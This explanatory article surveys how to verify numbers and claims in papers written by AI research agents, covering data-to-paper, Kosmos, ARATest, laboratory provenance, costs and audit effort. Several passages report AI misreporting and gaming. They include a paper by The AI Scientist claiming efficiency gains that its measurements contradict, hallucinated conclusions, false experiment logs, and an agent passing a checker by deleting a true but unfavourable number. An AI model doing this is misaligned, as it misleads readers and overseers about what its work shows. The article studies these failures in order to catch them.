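data-to-paper offers some of the best evidence on interpretation, because Ifargan and colleagues read its manuscripts closely and separated the tables from the text. They gave the system two public datasets and let it choose its own research questions. One held 253,680 responses to a US health survey, and the other recorded Twitter interactions between members of Congress. The system wrote five papers on each.

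The tables in all ten papers correctly represented the analysis. Eight papers had only minor faults, such as generic phrasing or exaggerated novelty, and two had major errors. In one of the health papers, the analysis was right, but the model hallucinated while setting the research goal and drew conclusions that went beyond what it had tested. In one of the Congress papers, the analysis was wrong, which led to unfounded statements about how party membership relates to social interactions.

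Linking the numbers to their sources wouldn't have prevented either error. In the health paper, the links would have led to a good analysis of something other than what the conclusions were about.

The team also asked the system to repeat two published studies, giving it each study's data and research goal. It ran ten times on each:

- The neonatal study looked at a change of policy in an intensive care unit for newborns. The change was associated with which treatment babies received but not with how they fared, so a good paper had to report one positive and one negative finding. All ten analyses were correct. Two papers misinterpreted them, and in one of those the mistake changed the overall conclusion.
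- The intubation study compared ways of predicting how deep to place a breathing tube in a child. It needed several machine-learning models, as well as simpler formulas to compare them with. With the original goal, 90% of the papers had errors. When the team asked for fewer models and changed almost nothing else, the rate fell to between 10% and 20%.

The intubation result is the most useful of these because it shows that the error rate on a small task may be a poor guide to the error rate on a larger one. The broader goals also took more rounds of correction at the data-analysis step, so a developer might use the number of rounds as a warning of errors. Two or three one-sentence human comments per run, usually made while the model was writing code, were enough to get consistently accurate papers even for the harder goals.

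These figures are weak evidence about current agents or about number links. The models had a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so they were the ChatGPT models of 2023. Most of the manuscripts date from before the team added the links. The people who built data-to-paper also did the checking. Today's models would probably handle the intubation study much better, but that is a guess until someone repeats the test.

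Kosmos, a research agent from the company Edison Scientific, is more recent, and its reports cite either code or a published paper for every statement. In their 2025 paper *Kosmos*, Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from three reports. Overall, 79.4% were accurate, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
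| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis, which combines findings into a conclusion | 57.9% |

A reader can check the first kind of statement fairly directly by following its citation to the code. In a synthesis statement, the step that joins the sources may be wrong even when each source is right. The percentages imply only 19 synthesis statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to about four-fifths. Still, the gap is in the expected direction, and it's a reason to read the discussion section of such a report more sceptically than the results.

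### Turning a sentence into a test

Some interpretations are simple enough to compute. A template can choose between "more" and "less", and a program can check a whole claim if somebody writes down exactly what would make it true.

He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, do this with a library called ARATest. It borrows from property-based testing, in which a programmer states a rule that should always hold, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original", and software tries the rule on many inputs. In ARATest the rule is a research claim and the inputs are results. For each claim, somebody writes a declaration that fixes three things:

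1. which cases the claim covers
2. which measured quantities it compares
3. what relation must hold between them, including how to treat rounding or uncertainty

The program then checks the relation in every case, marks it true, false or undecided, and combines the results into a verdict of "holds", "violated" or "inconclusive".

Suppose the agent writes that G88S destabilises the protein more than A42V "at all three temperatures tested". The declaration covers those temperatures, compares the two predicted effects, and treats any difference smaller than 0.1 kcal/mol as too close to call. With invented results:

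| Temperature | G88S minus A42V | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0.68 | True |
| 37 °C | 0.41 | True |
| 50 °C | 0.05 | Undecided |

The verdict is "inconclusive" because the claim covers all three temperatures and one is undecided. If the difference at 50 °C were -0.30, the verdict would be "violated", and ARATest would return that case as a witness, which is evidence anyone can use to repeat the check. The weaker claim "at two or more of the three temperatures" would hold either way.

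Testing a claim fairly requires a written record of which cases it covers. One of the papers that He and colleagues used claims that, on four named datasets, a measure called LCA distance predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data better than ordinary accuracy does. The correlations support this on all four. On a fifth dataset, ImageNet-v2, ordinary accuracy has the higher correlation, at 0.980 compared with 0.582 for LCA distance. The claim explicitly excludes that dataset, so anyone who included it in a test would wrongly conclude that the claim is false.

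This also lets ARATest detect some selective reporting. When every covered case holds, it checks recorded cases that the declaration leaves out. If one of those fails, ARATest records a documented boundary when the claim states the exclusion and reports an overclaim when it doesn't. ARATest could therefore catch an agent that tested 50 °C, got -0.30 and wrote only about the other two temperatures, provided the 50 °C result is in the evidence that ARATest reads.

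### How many claims can a program test?

He and colleagues tried ARATest on 33 structured research records, which link a paper's claims to its code and evidence. They contained 243 claims:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| No declaration fully tied to evidence | 189 |
| Inconclusive | 14 |
| Held | 32 |
| Violated | 8 |

The program decided 40 claims, about one in six. Five of those decisions only checked summaries reported in the papers. He and colleagues designed their test types using these same claims, so the program could well decide a smaller share of the claims in new papers.

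Two of the eight violations were real errors in published papers, which their authors confirmed. In each paper, a sentence gave numbers that contradicted the paper's table. A reference from the sentence to the table would have prevented both errors. Another four violations came from the structured records, not the papers. In a separate check, ARATest found that the model that compiled a record had swapped two column headings in a table, although the published claim was correct. A person therefore has to look into each violation, and ARATest reports them as warnings.

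ARATest works very well on claims that do have a declaration. He and colleagues planted 553 faults in tables, and ARATest found all of them with no false alarms on 19 correct tables. Given the same evidence, a language model found 342, and a second one with a calculator found 319. The models also took nine to ten times as long per check. The comparison somewhat favours ARATest, because someone had already done the difficult part, turning the sentence into a rule. The results are still a strong argument for using an ordinary program once the rule exists.

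ARATest can also have an agent run a paper's released code to produce new results to judge by the same rule. In six such tests on two peer-reviewed papers, four claims held. The other two runs showed behaviour that the published evidence couldn't have revealed, but both verdicts were inconclusive under the rules fixed in advance.

### Sentences that resist

Most of the 189 claims without a complete declaration need some other method of verification, according to He and colleagues. Sentences from an imagined protein report show why:

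| Sentence | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| "G88S is less stable than A42V." | The two stored values and the predictor's usual error |
| "All three predictors agree on the order." | Results from all three |
| "G88S is much less stable than A42V." | Someone to decide what counts as "much" |
| "G88S is less stable because serine disrupts the packing of the core." | A different experiment |
| "This is the first study to compare these variants." | A search of the literature |
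| "G88S is a promising target for a stabilising drug." | An expert's judgement |

A program can test the first two claims immediately. It can test the third once somebody sets a threshold, preferably before seeing the result. The stored values can't be used to test the claim about packing, because both would be the same even if the explanation were wrong. Agents may be particularly unreliable on this kind of claim. Research agents may defend mechanisms that their own data contradict, according to a 2026 paper by Eulig that Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite.

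Even when a sentence is testable, its declaration can require less than the sentence claims. Suppose the agent writes "much less stable" but declares only that the difference must be above zero. A difference of 0.01 would pass, and the report could mark a misleading claim as verified. He and colleagues intend the research agent to write the declarations itself while it does the research. They had each declaration reviewed for faithfulness to its claim before counting it, and an agent's report would need the same review, by someone who compares each sentence with its declaration.

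## What do these designs cost?

Before a writer can report a number by reference, somebody must store it under a name that the renderer can look up, whereas typing a number only requires knowing it. Storing adds almost no work for the predictor's 2.05, which the software logs anyway, but scientists also use many numbers that no program has stored.

### Numbers that are hard to reference

| Kind of number | Example | Workaround | Price |
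|---|---|---|---|
| Derived value thought of while writing | "50% more than A42V" | An expression in the sentence, or a new line in a script | The writer has to stop and define the calculation |
| Approximate value | "about 2 kcal/mol" | A reference with a rounding rule | Somebody has to choose the rule |
| Number word | "half again as harmful" | Software that picks the phrase from the value | A rule for each phrase, and stiffer prose |
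| Setting | "at 25 °C" | A reference to the record of the run | The software has to save every setting |
| Value from the literature | "an earlier study measured 1.9" | A stored entry with its citation and the exact passage | Somebody has to enter and check it |
| Reading from an image or instrument | A film thickness taken from a scan | A program that extracts it from the file, or entry by hand | New software for each file format, or trust in the person |

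Approximate values are hard to check if the model types them. Solatorio's tolerance policy can accept "about 2" in place of 2.05 only if the developer allows a difference of at least 0.05, and then "about 2.1" passes too. It's better to have the renderer round the stored value, because it can print only one answer.

Settings are easier, since they're usually in a file already. Wang and colleagues' system, XCIENTIST, builds its reports from configuration values as well as experimental outputs, but a configuration file may describe a plan that the run didn't complete. A program can confirm that a quoted passage contains a value taken from the literature, but someone still has to judge whether the earlier study measured the same thing under the same conditions.

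Laboratory readings are harder to trace. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook that people and agents share in a materials laboratory. Small programs called data file readers extract values from the instruments' files. To see how well the notebook kept track of its numbers, Penkov and Shen traced six studies that people had recorded by hand. Of the 26 stored values, 13 matched what the readers extracted from the attached files, 4 differed, and 9 were for quantities that no reader extracted.

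For example, the laboratory measured film thickness with a profilometer, which traces the height of a surface, but the file reader for that data returned only the total height range. Anyone who wanted the thickness had to work it out and type it in. The laboratory already maintains 28 file readers, and each new instrument or quantity may need another.

### Adding one percentage late

Suppose the agent is writing the abstract of the protein report and decides that a percentage would be clearer than 0.68 kcal/mol:

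```
(2.05 - 1.37) / 1.37  =  0.496, or about 50%
```

No program has stored this value, so a strict design like AutoResearchClaw's would reject a draft with it in the abstract. The percentage has to take a longer route:

1. The agent returns to the analysis and adds the calculation to a script.
2. The software runs the script and stores the result, 49.6.
3. The agent writes the sentence again.
4. The checker compares 50 with 49.6, which match only if it allows rounding to a whole number.

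An agent may well drop the percentage and keep the 0.68. That does little harm here, but readers of a long report could lose many helpful comparisons.

In Solatorio's permissive design, the addition takes no extra work. The model types "50%" and the renderer prints it unmarked, but it would print an incorrect "60%" the same way. Solatorio warns that readers may think the system is unreliable if the model leaves many numbers untagged.

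*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a compromise for agents that do financial research. The model attaches a hidden declaration to its numbers, which for a derived value includes an expression for calculating it. Software checks that the expression gives the reported result and that every input comes from an accepted tool result. Files that the model wrote or edited don't count as evidence. A derived percentage can therefore pass even if nobody stored it beforehand.

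With SymGen's notation, the software can do the calculation itself:

```
{{ ((g88s.ddg - a42v.ddg) / a42v.ddg * 100) | round | int }}%
```

This prints 50%, and the draft shows that the model divided by A42V's value. Dividing by G88S's value would give 33%, which is how much smaller A42V's effect is than G88S's. The renderer would print either figure without an error, so a reviewer has to check that the expression matches the words.

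Expressions seem the best default for late additions because they let the model add a comparison without going back to the analysis, and a short calculation is usually easy to review.

### When a system refuses a true number

A false rejection occurs when a check refuses a number that is correct. Even a low rate matters if one failure rejects the whole document. Suppose a check wrongly refuses one true number in 200. The agent-written papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked contained an average of 147 numbers, so if the mistakes are independent:

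```
chance that all 147 true numbers pass   0.995^147  =  0.48
chance of rejecting a correct paper     1 - 0.48   =  0.52
```

The rate of one in 200 is an assumption, because nobody has measured false rejections in a complete research agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker left many traceable numbers uncertified, but it was meant to sort numbers for review. AutoResearchClaw's stopped runs don't provide a rate either, since most stopped because they had no usable measurement.

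A rejection can waste the whole run, which may mean an hour of computing for data-to-paper, or weeks of work if a laboratory has to repeat an experiment. If the system lets the agent revise the draft instead, the agent can get it accepted by deleting a true number, including one that counts against its conclusion.

Wu and colleagues try several cheaper remedies before giving up:

1. The software tries to repair a broken reference.
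2. It looks for missing evidence, using tools that can read but not change anything.
3. It sends the failed checks back to the model, which revises the draft.
4. It removes unsupported measurements where its rules allow this, and checks the rest again.
5. If the draft still fails, it returns a fallback answer.

Limits on each kind of retry keep the process from running forever. Retrying within these limits is much better than rejecting everything at the first mismatch, but the fourth remedy, removing an unregistered number, can change what a report means. If the agent wrote "G88S is destabilised by 2.05 kcal/mol, although a second method gave 0.4" and the 0.4 was unregistered, removing it would leave the reader with no warning that the methods disagreed. A visible placeholder would at least show that something is missing.

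Developers can avoid some false rejections by accepting values that a person enters. In the materials laboratory, a rule that allowed only values matching the readers' output would have refused 13 of the 26 values, including the nine that no reader could supply. But accepting hand-entered values also lets in people's mistakes. One hand-entered coating thickness was 319.4 metres. In another study, someone entered a hardness of 14.1 gigapascals, but reading the stored file again gave 8.97.

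The exception for hand-entered values also has to exclude agents. Language models made 26% of the writes to this notebook over seven months, some of them through Penkov's account. The audit trail marked which writes came through the agents' interface, but a renderer that checked only the account name would have treated the agents' writes through Penkov's account as a person's entries. A hand-entered value should therefore carry a record of who or what entered it, and the report should label it as entered by hand.

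### Running the work again

An executable document can use a cache, which saves the result of each step and reuses it until the step's code or inputs change. This is a middle option between re-running everything at each build and only looking up stored results.

| | Re-run everything | Cache | Stored results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training runs | Full cost at every build | Full cost after a relevant change | Cost paid once |
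| Random variation | Numbers may change at every build | Numbers change when a step runs again | Numbers stay fixed |
| Restricted data | Everyone who builds the report needs access | Access needed when a step runs again | No access to the raw data needed |
| Updated packages | The code may fail or give new results | The cache may miss the change | Stored values don't change |
| Main weakness | Expense | An old value may look current | A false value stays until someone checks it |

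Re-running the analysis each time a report is rebuilt is practical when the analysis is quick. AutoResearchClaw stops an experiment after 5 to 10 minutes by default, according to Liu and colleagues, so repeating one costs little. InnovationEval allowed each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. Repeating a run of that length would cost $6,000 at an assumed $2 per hour, which is too much to spend on rebuilding a report after correcting a typo.

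A cache saves most of the cost of rerunning code, but someone has to decide which changes should trigger a rerun. If the cache tracks only the code, it can reuse an old result after someone replaces the dataset. Tracking every package version as well can mean repeating a week of training after an update that doesn't affect the results.

Random variation causes trouble even if computing is free. Suppose a new method beats the baseline by 0.3 percentage points in one build and loses by 0.1 in the next, because training started from different random numbers. The words "improves accuracy" would then be wrong in the second version. Fixing the random seed helps, although some GPU computations still vary slightly. For a paper about a particular experiment, it's better to store all the runs and print their average.

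*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a strict system for working from stored results. The system freezes the raw files and records a hash of each. When a later step turns results into an output such as a figure, the system records hashes of the source, the script and the output, and rejects files from anywhere else. That step may not average or smooth the data, or remove outliers. This prevents unnoticed changes to the results before they reach the report, but the agent must calculate any averages earlier.

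Reports with stored results still need upkeep, because someone may later want to rerun the code. AutoResearchClaw runs its experiments in a container image with more than 80 scientific Python packages preinstalled. Saving such an image with the report makes the code more likely to run later. Without one, old code often fails. Penkov and Shen cite a study in which only 12% of the R scripts in a public archive ran without errors. The most common causes of failure were missing files, library versions or folder paths.

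They added a less demanding test to their own notebook. The notebook now records each stored value's source file, the reader's version, and any selection a person made or formula the server applied. A drift check reruns the readers on the stored files and flags any stored value that the current reader no longer reproduces. It can't detect a badly calibrated instrument because it doesn't repeat the experiment.

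The older records show why the drift check needs those details. When the hardness value changed from 14.1 to 8.97, the database couldn't show whether someone had altered the file, updated the reader or selected a different measurement. Agents recorded two later studies with the new system, and every stored value kept its source and none had drifted. This is promising, but the developers ran the test themselves and on only two studies.

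### The price of one report

Published figures are for whole runs, so they don't show how much of the cost comes from referencing. AutoResearchClaw costs about $3 to $15 per run in language-model use. *EDM-ARS* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports $2 to $5 per paper for a system that writes research on educational data.

By a rough estimate, the references themselves cost little. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge per token. If a reference takes 15 more tokens than typed digits, 147 references add about 2,200 tokens. AutoResearchClaw's prompt library alone contains about 46,000 tokens. SymGen's indirect method costs more.

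Checking should also be quick. Solatorio shows that the time it takes grows in proportion to how many numbers the text contains, since each one needs a single lookup and a simple comparison. Solatorio concludes that the delay is negligible compared with the time a model takes to write, but reports no timings. Retries and abandoned runs probably use far more compute than references or lookups, but none of these systems reports that compute separately.

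### Should readers have to re-run anything?

The largest burden of these designs may be the time readers spend checking the reports. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that checking becomes the bottleneck once agents can produce papers easily. They call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. Reviewers may use only the report, the cited sources, and a structured record that links claims to evidence. An agent fails this test if reviewers have to repeat experiments or piece together its reasoning from logs.

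Rasheed and colleagues' main example is a paper by The AI Scientist, an early research agent from Sakana AI, which was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. They report that the new method used 23% more operations and took 18% longer, but the paper claimed improved efficiency because accuracy had gone up. Evaluators spent hours tracing the problem through code and logs. Re-running the experiment would only have produced the same measurements. A link from the word "efficiency" to a measurement of accuracy would have exposed the mistake much faster.

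Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring audit effort as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. As a quick substitute, a program could count the steps and sources behind each claim. They haven't tested either measure, and the count could mislead because a single step that leads to a 2,000-line script may take longer to check than five steps through simple tables.

Re-running the code is useful because the evidence itself can be false. In Dong's test, re-running it exposed most of the false logs that a comparison of files had missed. A reader who only follows links has to trust that the stored results came from the stated code.

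Re-execution requires working code, the original data and enough computing power. Penkov and Shen cite a study of 204 papers from the journal *Science*. The researchers obtained the data and code for 44% of them and reproduced the findings of 26%. A successful re-run also doesn't fix bugs or unsupported conclusions.

The definition is most useful as a minimum standard, because nobody should have to repeat an experiment to find out which result supports a sentence. But it is too strict when it rules out every system whose claims need re-execution. If software can rerun a ten-minute analysis and compare the results automatically, this may take less of the reviewer's time than reading a long chain of evidence.

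For expensive work, reviewers can check all the links and re-run only a sample. Yin and colleagues suggest concentrating on a few high-risk claims, such as numerical comparisons and claims of novelty. A random sample can easily miss false logs. If 2 of a report's 20 experiments have false logs and the reviewer repeats 5 at random, the reviewer has about a 45% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. So it makes sense to start with the experiments that the main conclusion depends on.

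### Making papers more predictable

Developers can also reduce the work of checking by limiting what an agent may study and write. EDM-ARS uses one survey, which followed about 23,500 US students from ninth grade into the years after high school. It writes only papers about predicting an outcome, such as whether a student ever attended college.

The limits let the system's developers write rules based on knowledge of the survey. People have described about 95 variables by hand, including when the survey collected each one. The software rejects any plan that uses later information to predict an earlier outcome. It also requires between 3 and 30 predictors, and normally abandons a study if fewer than 1,000 students have usable data. Every analysis trains the same six families of models and saves its results in a file with a fixed structure.

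The paper also has a fixed structure, because the model fills marked slots in a LaTeX template with prose instead of writing the whole document from scratch. Pan and colleagues say this makes the document much more likely to compile. If the automated reviewer still hasn't approved the work after two rounds of revision, the system writes the paper anyway, with an "unverified" warning at the top and the full review as an appendix. This preserves work that a stricter system would discard, but it relies on readers taking the warning seriously.

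The slots hold prose, and Pan and colleagues don't describe any number references, so the model presumably still types the numbers. But references would be easy to add to a template like this, because every study produces the same kinds of result. A developer could write the results sentence once, with references for the best model, its score and the number of students.

These designs produce repetitive papers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that every introduction opens with why the outcome matters, every results section lists the predictors in order of importance, and every discussion follows the same pattern. The restrictions also make the system hard to adapt to other work, because a new dataset needs its own rules and a causal study needs different methods.

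They expect the narrow scope to make the system more reliable than a general research agent. That is plausible, because the software can prevent known mistakes. But they haven't yet run their planned comparison with papers by human researchers, so the benefit hasn't been shown.

### Where strict references are worth the trouble

Strict references take little work when a team repeats the same analysis and reports most of its results in tables. A laboratory that tests new protein variants every week can define "change in stability" once and use the definition hundreds of times. Among the studies Penkov and Shen audited, references would have been much easier to introduce in the X-ray optics work, where 11 of the 14 values already matched the readers' output, than in the work on coatings, etching and tribology (friction and wear), where only 2 of 12 did.

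Naming and describing every intermediate value would slow down exploratory research, where an agent may invent a new measure and abandon it within hours, and much of the work may never be reported. A sensible compromise is to let the agent type numbers freely in its working notes and require references only for results that reach the final report. The software still has to log the runs from the start so that those results can be referenced later.

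Another problem in laboratory work is that important information may never pass through a program. For example, a person may choose which part of a microscope image to measure or which of two fitted curves to accept. A reference can include that choice only if the person records it at the time.

Recording where numbers come from may be easier for agents than for people. In two studies that agents recorded in the older notebook, they wrote the source file, the job and the accepted fit beside every number they reported, and all the values that Penkov and Shen spot-checked matched the files. But the agents put this information in ordinary text. One agent stored 14 input values and no results in the notebook's table of values, and the other attached 397 files but stored no values there. Penkov and Shen therefore gave agents separate fields for a number's source, so that software can follow the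 links that agents were already writing in prose.
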